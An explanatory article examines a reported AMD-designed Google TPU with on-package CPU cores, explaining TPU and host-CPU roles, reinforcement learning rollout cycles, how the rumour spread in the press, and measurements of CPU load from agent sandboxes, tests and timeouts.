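# Why Google's reported AMD-designed TPU would put CPU cores in the same package for reinforcement learning

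## What are a TPU, its host CPU and a reinforcement learning run?

A tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. Like the data-centre GPUs that Nvidia and AMD sell, it is a kind of accelerator. Google uses TPUs for its own Gemini models and rents them to other companies through its cloud service. Every TPU works alongside a general-purpose processor, the host CPU, which today sits in a separate package. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients that Google was rumoured to be working with AMD on a tenth-generation TPU. It also said that Google and its customers wanted TPUs with CPU cores inside the package for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Tom's Hardware covered the note in *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU*. The reported hybrid TPU is unconfirmed and has no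 published specification.

### What each processor does well

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which suits specialised hardware because the arithmetic grows faster than the data. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications but involves only about n² numbers, so doubling n gives the chip four times as much data to fetch and eight times as much arithmetic to do. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* points out that few algorithms have this property, and that it makes it easy to keep a lot of arithmetic hardware busy without waiting for memory.

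A TPU exploits this with a systolic array, a grid of simple units that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running total and pass the result to a neighbour. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the grid in recent TPUs measures 256 by 256, or 65,536 units, and the chip does not access memory during a matrix multiplication. Very little of the chip is devoted to control. *How To Scale Your Model* gives an example in which one small control core directs 2,048 vector arithmetic units and four matrix units. This design works well when every unit does the same thing to a regular block of data, but badly when a program must check one value before choosing its next step.

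A CPU has far fewer arithmetic units than a TPU, but each core can follow its own sequence of instructions, branch depending on the data, and switch between unrelated programs. Compilers, web browsers and test suites are mostly code that needs this flexibility. The same is true of an operating system, which starts programs, manages files and network connections, and keeps programs from interfering with one another. According to Google Cloud, a CPU can run a word processor, control a rocket engine or execute bank transactions, none of which a TPU can do.

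A TPU therefore cannot operate alone. The host CPU runs Linux and the user's program, prepares the data, and places it in a queue from which the TPU copies it into its own memory. When the TPU has finished, it puts the results in a second queue for the host to read. Preparing the data can be the slow part. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) say in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that Google's newer Arm-based host CPU, Axion, removed a bottleneck caused by data preparation on the host.

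### Dies, packages and four places for a CPU

A die is a rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the housing that holds one or more dies and connects them to a circuit board. Lithography machines can expose only a limited area at once, which limits the size of a die. A defect also wastes more silicon on a large die than on a small one. Designers get around both problems with chiplets, which are smaller dies that share a package and work as one chip.

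Google already puts several dies in one TPU package. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) presented the seventh-generation TPU as the company's first with two compute dies. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sit beside those dies. Each stack is a pile of memory dies, close enough to the processor for very many short wires to connect the two. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* inferred that each stack holds eight 3 GB memory dies, which gives 24 GB per stack and 192 GB for the whole package. That total matches Google's published figure.

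The host CPU has its own package and its own, slower memory. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes four TPU chips attached to one CPU host over PCIe, the standard link for attaching devices to a processor. A virtual machine with four chips has 960 GB of host memory, 224 virtual CPUs and 768 GB of HBM across the four TPUs. Makhija (2025), in *TPU Rack Overview*, shows the TPUs and hosts in Google's racks on separate trays, connected by a PCIe cable rather than by wires across a circuit board, as in many servers.

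The number of accelerators per CPU varies. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the eighth-generation TPU 8i has one Axion CPU for every two TPUs. The TPU 8tx, from the same generation, uses AMD's EPYC server processors as hosts, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. In all these systems the CPU is a discrete host CPU, meaning that it has its own package.

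That is only one of the places where a designer can put a CPU:

| Placement of the CPU | What lies between it and the accelerator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same die | Wires within one piece of silicon | Phone processors with a built-in neural-network unit |
| Same package | A short link between neighbouring dies | The reported hybrid TPU (unconfirmed) |
| Same server | A circuit board, or a cable between trays | Ironwood and its host CPU |
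| Another server | The data-centre network | Clusters of CPU machines that run agents' code |

Putting CPU cores on the accelerator's die gives the shortest connection, but the cores take up area that the matrix units could use, and both have to be made with the same manufacturing process. On-package CPU cores avoid both constraints because they have their own die beside the accelerator's dies. At the far end of the table is CPU capacity sold separately from TPUs, which Google already offers for agents. Fisher's *Arm and Google Cloud redefine agentic AI infrastructure with Axion processors* describes Agent Sandbox, a service that runs on Axion machines.

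A CPU and an accelerator in the same package do not necessarily share memory. They might if the designers gave them a coherent link, which lets two processors use the same memory while the hardware keeps their copies of the data consistent. Ironwood's two compute chiplets, for example, sit side by side in one package, but each has its own 96 GB of HBM. According to Google Cloud's documentation, software sees them as two separate devices that exchange data through explicit operations. The phrase "in the same package" in the August 2026 note therefore doesn't specify how closely the CPU cores and the matrix units would work together.

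### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's development, when the model can already write fluent text and code. The aim is to make it better at finishing tasks. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, and divides reinforcement learning into a repeating cycle of rollout, reward and training.

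The task might be a bug report and a copy of the faulty program. A controlling program first creates a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where the model can do no damage, and loads the faulty program into it. The software running in the sandbox is the environment, which receives the model's actions, carries them out and returns the results.

The model, called the policy in this role because it chooses the actions, then reads the bug report and writes a command, perhaps one to open a file. The environment executes the command and returns the file's contents. The model reads them and writes another command, and so on until it declares the bug fixed or runs out of turns. Gao and colleagues say software tasks typically take 30 to 50 turns, while one of their game environments takes a single turn. This stage is called the rollout, and the complete record of one attempt's actions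 and observations is called a trajectory. Each training step needs a batch of trajectories, so hundreds or thousands of environments run at the same time.

A rollout alternates between the accelerator and the CPU. The accelerator generates text in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the new text at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decoding, it produces its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Memory speed usually limits decoding because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every token. To avoid reprocessing the earlier conversation at each turn, the system stores intermediate results in a KV cache, which normally stays in HBM and takes up space there even while the model waits for the environment. The environment runs commands and programs, which is ordinary CPU work.

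Reward computation then turns each finished trajectory into a score. For a bug fix, the system can run the program's tests and award 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. For other tasks, a short script checks the answer against a rule. If no simple check exists, a second language model may assign the score, in which case this step needs accelerators too.

The system uses the scores to update the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times and the system compares each score with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. After rescaling, these differences set the direction and size of the update, which makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts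 less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update despite the computing time it used.

Finally, the machines that generate text need the new weights. For a model with 32 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues moved 61 GB from the training cluster to the generating cluster, which took 9.4 seconds over a fast network protocol (RDMA) and nearly 30 seconds over the ordinary one (TCP). One exchange between a model and its environment carries far less data, from a few kilobytes to a few megabytes. Once the weights arrive, the cycle starts again with new tasks.

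Pre-training, the earlier and longer stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, has no such loop. Engineers collect and prepare the data in advance, so it doesn't depend on what the model does. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) draws the same contrast for the later stages of training, between feedback on outcomes and fixed demonstrations. The difference also affects hardware design. Gupta and Mugazambi describe a feature of the TPU 8t, which Google aims at pre-training, that moves stored training data straight into the TPU without passing through the host CPU. An environment can't use an equivalent shortcut, because some processor has to execute the model's commands before there is anything to send.

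Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* assigns both reinforcement learning and inference, the everyday running of finished models, to the other main chip of that generation, the TPU 8i. The pairing makes sense because a rollout is largely text generation. Vahdat announced in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google had doubled the number of physical CPU hosts per server for the TPU 8i. He presented this as a system-wide efficiency gain and did not tie it to reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about why Google might want CPU cores even closer to the TPU.

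### Synchronous and asynchronous training

The stages of the cycle suit different machines, so many developers use disaggregation, which gives each stage its own pool of hardware and connects the pools by a network. Gao and colleagues train on GPUs that are fast at arithmetic, generate text on whichever GPU type fits the task, and run environments on clusters of CPU servers. Developers who split the work this way also have to decide when one pool should wait for another.

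In synchronous training, a step cannot begin until every trajectory of the previous step is complete. *DORA* (2026) calls this rule a batch barrier. It ensures that all the data comes from the current model, but one slow trajectory can leave expensive accelerators idle. Asynchronous training drops the barrier, so some machines keep generating while others update the weights, but the model then learns from some trajectories that slightly older versions produced. Developers usually cap that lag by requiring v − w ≤ K, where v is the version being trained, w is the version that produced the trajectory, and K is a small number they choose. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a strict limit of K = 1. The Motif team discards any older trajectory and also limits how much weight the update can give to a trajectory whose probabilities have shifted since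 the older version generated it.

Data can go stale while the attempt is still running or while the finished trajectory waits for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures the two separately. A slow environment makes the attempt take longer. That delay can leave accelerators idle in synchronous training, while in asynchronous training some of it makes the data older instead.

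## What was reported in August 2026, and what has been confirmed?

The press coverage of the reported hybrid TPU comes from one paragraph in a SemiAnalysis client note. Someone using the name Sean quoted the paragraph on X, and Tom's Hardware reported on it on 16 August 2026. Two days later, *Reports* (Patrizio, 2026), published by Network World, linked to both the X post and the Tom's Hardware article. On 19 August, *传闻谷歌找上 AMD，扩展 TPU v10 合作对象* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, described the note as leaked. Other outlets based their coverage on the Tom's Hardware article. Because all these articles depend on the same paragraph, their number doesn't make the rumour more likely to be true.

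### What SemiAnalysis wrote

The SemiAnalysis paragraph makes three claims with different degrees of confidence. The first is that Google is working with AMD on a TPU project in the v10 generation. SemiAnalysis introduced this claim with "Market chatter suggests", so it was passing on industry talk without vouching for it. It added that this would be AMD's first real involvement in a custom AI ASIC. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed for one kind of job, and AMD would help design this one for a particular customer.

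The second claim is that AMD's IP, the designs and techniques it owns and can reuse or license, might attract Google. SemiAnalysis singled out advanced packaging and SoIC, a TSMC method for bonding dies on top of one another. It added that AMD's CPU designs "could also be a draw". SemiAnalysis presented all of this as a guess about Google's motives.

The third claim matters most for reinforcement learning (RL), and SemiAnalysis stated it without hedging. It wrote that both Google and its TPU customers are pushing for "on-package CPU cores for RL workloads". They want these cores but may not get them. SemiAnalysis did not name the customers or the TPU generation they hoped would include the cores.

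SemiAnalysis is probably better placed to know what TPU users want than to know about a secret contract with AMD. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) acknowledges help from 15 named Google employees on a TPU benchmark and reports that many TPU customers were asking for results on agent workloads. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) lists Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Google's TPU customers. These contacts make the third claim more credible, although the work described concerns the software and performance of existing chips, not the design of future ones.

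### The missing link between AMD and the CPU cores

SemiAnalysis wrote that AMD may have a TPU project, that Google wants TPUs with CPU cores in the package, and that Google's interest in such TPUs might help explain AMD's project. It did not write that AMD's project is the TPU with on-package CPU cores. They may be the same chip, but AMD could also be contributing packaging to an ordinary v10 TPU while another company works on the one with CPU cores.

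The argument for a single chip comes from Tom's Hardware. It reasoned that Google had developed nine generations of TPUs with Broadcom designing the silicon, so Google hardly needed AMD for a conventional TPU. It therefore thought AMD was unlikely to build the v10i, for inference, or the v10t, for training. It thought Google was more likely to want something a CPU maker could offer, such as CPU designs, programmable logic, interconnects or packaging expertise. CPU cores are only one of these possibilities, though Tom's Hardware considered them the most noteworthy.

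This argument assumes that Broadcom is Google's only design partner, which seems doubtful. *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 "Triggerfish"* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company MediaTek developed the eighth-generation inference chip and Broadcom developed the training chip. If so, Google has already had a second company design a conventional TPU and might do the same with a third.

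Google also appears to be adding suppliers. TrendForce's *Marvell, AMD Reportedly Shake Up Google TPU Race* says Broadcom revealed on its June earnings call that Google was looking for other suppliers. It also cites a Reuters report that Marvell, another chip designer, had struck a deal to help Google develop custom AI chips. The deal gives Google an option on a stake in Marvell worth up to $12.2 billion. AMD might simply be another supplier, in which case its involvement would reveal little about CPU cores.

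### How the claims hardened as they spread

Some of the shift from reporting a rumor to stating it as fact began at Tom's Hardware. Its article opened by stating that Google "has teamed up with AMD", although the note it relied on mentioned only market chatter. The article later added "if accurate". The next day the Chinese hardware site 超能网 published *谷歌邀请AMD设计下一代TPU* (2026), whose headline translates in part as "Google invites AMD to design next-generation TPU". The headline used "may" for the CPU cores but not for AMD's role.

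Patrizio's Network World article combined talk of a project and a wish for a feature into a claim that Google and AMD "are exploring" a hybrid accelerator with CPU cores in the package. IT之家 still treated the AMD project as a rumour but changed the third claim to say that Google and its customers were developing a chip that combines TPU and CPU. It also replaced SoIC, the stacking method, with "SoC IP", a much broader term for the designs that go into a system on a chip.

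tbreak, a technology site with a focus on the Gulf, moved an opinion from one source to another. It credited SemiAnalysis with the view that AMD was unlikely to implement the v10i or v10t, although that was Tom's Hardware's own reasoning. It also told readers that the project, per the SemiAnalysis note, centres on a hybrid design. Anyone who started from this version would think that SemiAnalysis had both reported the hybrid chip and ruled out the alternatives. Yet tbreak was clear about the status of the whole story, which it called unconfirmed. TrendForce, too, kept the condition "if confirmed".

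tbreak also credits SemiAnalysis with the claim that one CPU per accelerator is sometimes the optimal ratio. The paragraph that both it and Tom's Hardware reproduced contains no ratio, so the claim must come from something else SemiAnalysis wrote, if the credit is right. Similar ideas were in circulation well before August. Burke (2026), an analyst at the Futurum Group, wrote in February that agents and reinforcement learning were pushing the ratio of CPUs to GPUs in AI clusters back toward 1:1. TrendForce's *All Eyes on CPU* quotes Intel's management as expecting a move from one CPU for every four GPUs towards parity or beyond, a forecast that suits a company that sells CPUs. Burke and Intel were describing a trend, which is a weaker claim than that 1:1 is optimal. Nor does any such ratio require a shared package, since a data centre can reach it by adding CPU servers.

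### An earlier report of CPU cores in a TPU package

On-package CPU cores had already been reported in June 2026, for a different chip and a different partner. On 23 June, Mujtaba relayed a report by the research firm FundaAI about a ninth-generation TPU code-named Triggerfish. According to FundaAI, MediaTek is developing the chip and has added a CPU tile, a small die of CPU cores, to the package that holds the main compute die. The tile is meant to handle switching between training and inference. A reinforcement learning run does something similar when it alternates between rollouts and weight updates.

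The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had written about the same chip a day earlier, in a post whose title named AI agents and reinforcement learning as the chip's targets. According to The Tech Outlook's *Google TPU v9 Triggerfish With MediaTek Tipped*, Kuo described a new "simulation die" and expected the upgraded chip to ease the "CPU wall" and the "memory wall". The simulation die is probably FundaAI's CPU tile under another name. If so, the name suggests that it would run reinforcement learning environments, many of which simulate a task for the model, but The Tech Outlook does not report Kuo saying this.

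These June reports make it more likely that Google wants CPU cores in the package, because two other analyst sources had described such a design before SemiAnalysis mentioned the demand. The sources may not be independent, since analysts who follow the same supply chain may hear the same rumours. TrendForce notes that MediaTek has never officially confirmed that it works on TPUs.

The June reports weaken the case for AMD's supposed role. If MediaTek can supply a TPU with on-package CPU cores one generation earlier, Google does not strictly need a CPU maker to get one. The customers' wishes that SemiAnalysis mentioned could even refer to Triggerfish. AMD might then be competing to supply a better version of an existing idea, or working on something else.

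### What the companies have said

Neither Google, AMD nor Broadcom had publicly confirmed a v10 project with AMD by early December 2026. tbreak noted that Google and AMD had not commented on the report. Their silence is weak evidence either way. If MediaTek did develop the TPU 8i, as Mujtaba reported, a design partner can stay silent even after the chip has been announced.

Zhitong Finance's *Rumor has it that Google (GOOGL.US) will join hands with AMD* covered a note by Matt Bryson, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush. Bryson called the story a rumour and did not claim to have checked it. He thought that Google choosing AMD over Broadcom, Intel or others would be a trend worth watching, and that the rumour alone showed the value of chip-design skills and reusable designs. The same article stated the claim more firmly than SemiAnalysis's original note had, reporting that SemiAnalysis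 believed Google would use AMD to design the tenth-generation TPU.

Google and AMD have publicly confirmed a separate collaboration that is easy to confuse with the rumoured one. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) covered AMD's November announcement about the EPYC host CPUs for the TPU 8tx. The announcement shows that the companies work together on TPU systems, but AMD can sell Google finished server processors without helping to design a TPU. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* covered the 8tx alongside the TPU 8i Max, which puts two TPU chips in one package.

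Google has come closer to the third claim in public remarks about demand for CPUs. At its 2026 Cloud Next conference, Amin Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, predicted that the "CPU will come back" because agents need a lot of general-purpose computing, according to TrendForce's *All Eyes on CPU*. His prediction is consistent with a TPU that has on-package CPU cores, but equally consistent with larger orders of ordinary Axion servers.

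SemiAnalysis has written little publicly on the subject. In their September article, Ibarra and colleagues mentioned v10 only in an advertisement for the firm's paid estimates, and the free part of the article does not mention an AMD-designed TPU or on-package CPU cores. In November, Shan and colleagues advertised quarterly shipment estimates for v10. SemiAnalysis therefore expects a tenth generation to ship, but these articles do not strengthen the rumour about AMD.

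### What remains unknown

The August paragraph gives few details. The table compares it with what Mujtaba and The Tech Outlook relayed about Triggerfish in June. Humufish, which appears in two rows, is the ninth-generation TPU that Kuo says Triggerfish is based on.

| Detail | Triggerfish (v9), reported in June | AMD's project (v10), reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Design partner | MediaTek | AMD |
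| On-package CPU cores | Yes, on a CPU tile | Not stated for this project |
| Type and number of cores | Not given | Not given |
| Memory | HBM4E, and 2 to 3 times the on-chip SRAM of Humufish | Not given |
| Packaging method | Not given | Not given, though AMD's packaging skills are a possible draw |
| Start of production | Late 2027, with large volumes in 2028 | Not given |
| Volume | About 1 to 2 million units | Not given |
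| Cost | About 30% more than Humufish | Not given |

The Triggerfish details are unconfirmed, and they can't be used to infer the missing details of AMD's project because the two chips would come from different generations and different partners.

The most important missing detail is the number of cores. A handful of on-package CPU cores could take over some of the host CPU's duties, but running all the environments of a large training run would take many more. "On-package CPU cores for RL workloads" could mean either. The type of core matters too, because AMD's EPYC processors and Google's Arm-based Axion use different instruction sets, and a program compiled for one does not run directly on the other.

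SemiAnalysis does not say in its paragraph whether the CPU cores would share the TPU's HBM, or whether the reported hybrid TPU would still need a discrete host CPU in the same server. Any estimate of the chip's timing is rough. If v10 follows v9, and Triggerfish reaches large volumes in 2028 as analysts expect, a v10 chip with CPU cores is unlikely to be available in quantity before then.

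## How much CPU work do environments and rewards take?

On-package CPU cores can help reinforcement learning only if they have enough work to do. Mathematics problems need almost no CPU work, while some coding agents spend more than half their time on tools that run on CPUs. The share of time spent in an environment does not directly measure CPU work, because other things, such as a congested network, can also slow the environment down.

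### One coding task from start to finish

A bug-fixing task usually arrives as a container image, a packaged copy of the files the sandbox needs, including parts of an operating system, the faulty program and the libraries it depends on. Unless the server already has a copy, it must download the image, decompress it and write the files to disk. *Readie* (2026) describes a test in which a sandbox took 17.4 seconds to become ready. Downloading and extracting the files specific to that sandbox took 15.0 seconds, about 86% of the wait, while starting the container and importing three software packages took 2.1 seconds. A faster processor would shorten the extraction but not the download.

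Developers can avoid much of this wait by preparing sandboxes in advance. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model partly on coding tasks. Before training, the team started each task's sandbox once and saved a snapshot. Each attempt then resumed from a copy of the snapshot within seconds. The sandboxes were microVMs, small virtual machines that each run their own operating-system kernel. Containers share the host's kernel, so they are lighter but isolate the model's code from the rest of the machine less strictly. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rollouts in lightweight containers spend most of their time on set-up and the agent's actions, while more strongly isolated sandboxes spend more time starting and becoming ready.

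The model then works through its 30 to 50 turns, sending each command to the sandbox over the network. Reading or editing a file takes very little processor time, but compiling the program or running part of its test suite can keep several cores busy. While the model writes its next command, the sandbox does almost no computation, but its files and running programs have to stay available because later commands depend on them.

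When the model marks the bug as fixed, Chang and colleagues copy the tests into the same sandbox, run them to get the score and then destroy the sandbox. *Sandman* (2026) describes a sandbox service for production training in which the trainer instead extracts the model's changes and applies them to a clean copy of the program in a separate grading sandbox. This keeps anything else the model did to its sandbox from affecting the tests, but each attempt needs two sandboxes.

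| Step | Main resource | What the CPU does |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the image | Network and disk | Decompresses files |
| Launch the sandbox | CPU and disk | Starts the container or virtual machine and loads libraries |
| Run the model's commands | CPU, in bursts | Compiles, searches and runs programs |
| Wait for the model | Memory | Almost nothing |
| Run the tests | CPU, with some disk | Executes the test suite |
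| Return the score | Network, for a tiny message | Almost nothing |
| Destroy the sandbox | Disk and CPU, briefly | Stops programs and deletes files |

### How many cores the sandboxes keep busy

Because sandboxes spend so long waiting, many of them can share a core. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs its sandboxes. One unit of the platform has nearly 160 servers, with a total of about 30,000 CPU cores and 250 TB of memory. At peak it runs about 380,000 sandboxes at once, or roughly 13 per core, with about 660 MB of memory for each sandbox. The unit handles about 3 million sandboxes a day, so even if every core worked around the clock, the average sandbox could use no more than about 14 minutes of one core's time.

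At DeepSeek's peak density, 128 simultaneous coding attempts would need about ten cores. That is probably too few, because DeepSeek's average includes lighter tasks and several sandboxes may need the processor at the same time. A sample request in the DSec report allows a sandbox up to four cores. If all 128 sandboxes reached that limit at once, they would need 512 cores. For a training run on 32 accelerators, these estimates range from about a third of a core to 16 cores per accelerator.

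A machine running many agents may run out of memory before it runs out of CPU cores. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that memory was the main limit on how many agents could share a machine, based on measurements of 144 coding tasks with two models. The agent software alone occupied about 185 MB, and tool calls caused bursts of memory use that reached 15.4 times the average. Demand for resources varied 20-fold between tasks and 1.8-fold between runs of the same task. A core count for the reported hybrid TPU, if published, would therefore not be enough to calculate how many environments the chip could run.

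### Web pages, mathematics and simulations

Web tasks involve more waiting on other computers. The search agent that Chang and colleagues trained can make up to 100 tool calls per question, including short Python calculations. Its queries to a search service and page downloads depend on remote servers and the network, while the local CPU mostly extracts text from the pages. Web tasks can also run against a simulated site, such as WebShop, an artificial online shop that Gao and colleagues use. Its tasks take 5 to 30 turns and do not depend on the speed of the public internet.

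Tasks that involve a whole desktop or phone need more local computing. Huang and colleagues use microVMs for many computer-use tasks, but for Android and software that needs graphics they use full virtual machines, which have the highest overhead of their sandbox types. Business software can also be demanding. In another stage of their training, Chang and colleagues gave each environment a database and a server with about 35 tools that read or change it. They ran 3,072 attempts per training step, and the work needed so much CPU time that they spread it across many machines.

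A mathematics problem may have no environment. The model writes one long answer, and a checker compares the result with a reference. In the reasoning stage of the Amazon training, 83.5% of the prompts asked for a clearly marked final answer, and the median reference answer was five tokens long. Some mathematics tasks let the model use a calculator or run code, but the version Gao and colleagues use takes fewer than five turns. In either case, the accelerator does nearly all the computation.

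The amount of computation that games and physical simulations need varies too much for any one figure to be typical. FrozenLake, a simple game in which the player crosses a frozen grid, takes 20 to 100 turns, but each move requires only a trivial calculation. A detailed physical simulation may take minutes for a single action. Some physics engines, such as Google's Brax, can run on accelerators, which leaves less work for the CPU, but other scientific tools run on CPU cores. One agent tested in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. For large molecules, this calculation took 85% to 88% of the total time.

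### Where a 366-second training step goes

Gao and colleagues measured complete training steps on coding tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs with a batch size of 128. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Five steps without environment failures averaged 366 seconds each. The table converts the published percentages into approximate times.

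| Part of the step | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 54% | 198 seconds |
| Training | 23% | 84 seconds |
| Environment start-up | 15% | 55 seconds |
| Other overheads | 8% | 29 seconds |

Running the model's commands added at most the last 29 seconds to the step. The commands may have used much more processor time than that, but the GPUs could generate text for other attempts while they ran. So in this experiment, starting the environments delayed training more than using them did.

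Five steps in which some environments failed took an average of 513 seconds, 147 seconds longer than the successful steps. Start-up accounted for 78% of rollout time in the steps with failures, compared with roughly a fifth in the successful ones. Gao and colleagues saw such failures about once in every ten steps of their production training. At that rate, failures would add about 15 seconds, or 4%, to the average step.

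Slow starts happened mainly because many servers downloaded container images at the same time, which saturated the network, and because launching many containers at once strained the host machines' processors and disks. The slowest starts took hundreds of seconds. Rollouts took up to 21.3% longer than ideal when fast environments had to wait for slow ones before the next round of generation.

Gao and colleagues solved most of the problem by caching copies of the images closer to the servers. Afterwards, more than 99.99% of environments started in under a minute. In Huang and colleagues' tests, downloading whole images in advance made a job take 1.7 times as long as fetching files only when a sandbox needed them. On-package CPU cores might help launch containers, but they would have to fetch the same images over the same network.

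Asynchronous training can hide only some of these delays. *Sandman* points out that a waiting attempt still occupies one of a limited number of slots, so slow starts can reduce the rate at which attempts finish. In a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, Gao and colleagues found that the training GPUs were idle for up to 62% of the longest step, which lasted 1.5 hours, because they were waiting for enough attempts to finish. Environments caused only part of this wait, since some attempts also produced far more text than others.

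Messages between the model and the environment caused little delay in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The largest transfer was 2.7 MB, and a transfer took 0.02 seconds on average and 1.4 seconds at most. At the average speed, transfers over 50 turns would take one second in total. Gao and colleagues say a trajectory can involve hundreds or thousands of exchanges. A thousand would take 20 seconds. They conclude that a stable network matters more here than a fast one.

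*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on a related training system from Alibaba, also states that environment interaction can take more than 15% of total training time. It cites a paper by Gao and others for this figure, so it is probably repeating the same measurement rather than confirming it.

### Tests, rules and judge models

Scoring an attempt is CPU work when a program can check the result. The simplest checks compare an answer with a reference or count the paragraphs in a response. Others inspect the environment's state, for example to see whether an agent created the right playlist in a music service's database. These checks usually need little computing.

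Running tests can take much more CPU work. For the first 23 steps of one stage of the Amazon training, the model attempted 128 programming problems per step, 64 times each. The system ran each of the resulting 8,192 programs against up to 50 tests, for up to 409,600 test runs per step. The programs do not depend on one another, so the work divides easily among many cores, but it arrives in bursts as the model finishes its answers. For bug fixes, the system runs the project's own tests and may have to build the software first.

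Correct answers to research questions can take many forms, so Chang and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter judge model to score 512 search trajectories per step. For open-ended conversation, they used a reward model, which outputs a number for each response instead of a written verdict. Some of their instruction-following tasks used short programs to check the rules that a program could check and a judge model to assess the rest.

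Accelerators reserved for such models can sit idle most of the time. In their SWE-bench experiment, Gao and colleagues reserved four of the 32 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter judge, and those four averaged only 7.4% utilisation. The judge had no work until attempts finished, and then it received many at once. Gao and colleagues later moved this work to a shared service. On-package CPU cores would not solve the problem, since a judge model needs the same matrix arithmetic as the model in training.

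### When a correct answer times out

Every test run needs a time limit, because a faulty program may never stop. The limit makes the score depend on CPU speed. Suppose the tests for a correct bug fix take 50 seconds on a free core, and the limit is 60 seconds. If other sandboxes on the machine leave only 70% of the core, the tests need about 71 seconds, so the system stops them at 60 and records a failure.

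This harms training more than a missing result would. In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight attempts were correct, and each scored 0.75 above the group's average. If one of the correct attempts times out and scores 0, the average falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and that attempt is 0.125 below it. The update then makes the tokens in a correct solution less likely.

A timeout can also mislead the model during an attempt. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which describes a lightweight system for training coding agents, limits each command to 60 seconds and the whole interaction to 300 seconds. Over 40 turns, that leaves an average of 7.5 seconds per turn for the model to write a command and the environment to run it. If a slow machine delays test results past the limit, the model may abandon a good fix or run out of time to finish it.

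To protect training, Chang and colleagues treat a timeout in the final tests as an infrastructure failure. They mark the attempt as aborted and remove it from its group before calculating the average, so it doesn't count as a wrong answer. The computing time spent on the attempt is lost, and the model may also escape a penalty for writing a program that is too slow.

*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated ten tool calls ten times each with three allocations of CPU cores and memory. Smaller allocations made the calls slower and their duration less predictable. In a separate comparison, agents' final scores sometimes changed, in either direction, when sandboxes competed for resources instead of each having a reserved share. The study's tasks include optimising programs for speed, where timing directly affects the score, so the effect on scores is probably smaller for ordinary bug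 fixes that finish well within the time limit.

Their solution is to delay a command until enough cores are free. The proxy that passes messages between the model and the sandbox holds back the model's reply, so to the agent the delay looks like slow text generation. Once the command starts, it runs at full speed. The delay still adds time to the training run, but it doesn't count toward the test's time limit.

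NVIDIA cites the same problem in marketing its Vera server CPU. It says that some evaluation jobs finish too late to influence the next training step, and that Vera runs sandboxes up to 1.5 times as fast as competing x86 processors. That would let more tests finish within their time limits, though NVIDIA does not say how many timeouts it prevents. Faster cores, or a guaranteed share of a core, would help wherever the CPU is, but moving the same cores into the accelerator's package would not make a test suite run faster.

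### Tool time in five agent workloads

Raj and colleagues examined the time that agents spend on tools more broadly, running five workloads on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel processor and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other had Nvidia's 72-core Grace processor and a faster H200 GPU. The table shows the main tool's share of total time on each machine.

| Workload | Main tool | RTX Pro 6000 machine | H200 machine |
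|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | Search through 115 GB of text | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Answering questions from the web | Program that summarises pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | Bash commands and Python programs | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Chemistry, large molecules | Calculation of molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Mathematics word problems | Remote calculator service | About 12% | About 23% |

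The mathematics figures are the remainder after subtracting the model's share (88% and 77%) from 100%. The calculator is an online service, so most of the time spent on it is not local CPU work.

On coding problems, running commands took 38% of the time for one set and 25% for another on the slower GPU, and up to 65% on the faster GPU. Raj and colleagues attribute the increase to faster text generation, which shortens the total time, so the tools take up a larger share of it. If that holds generally, each new generation of accelerators will make CPU performance more important.

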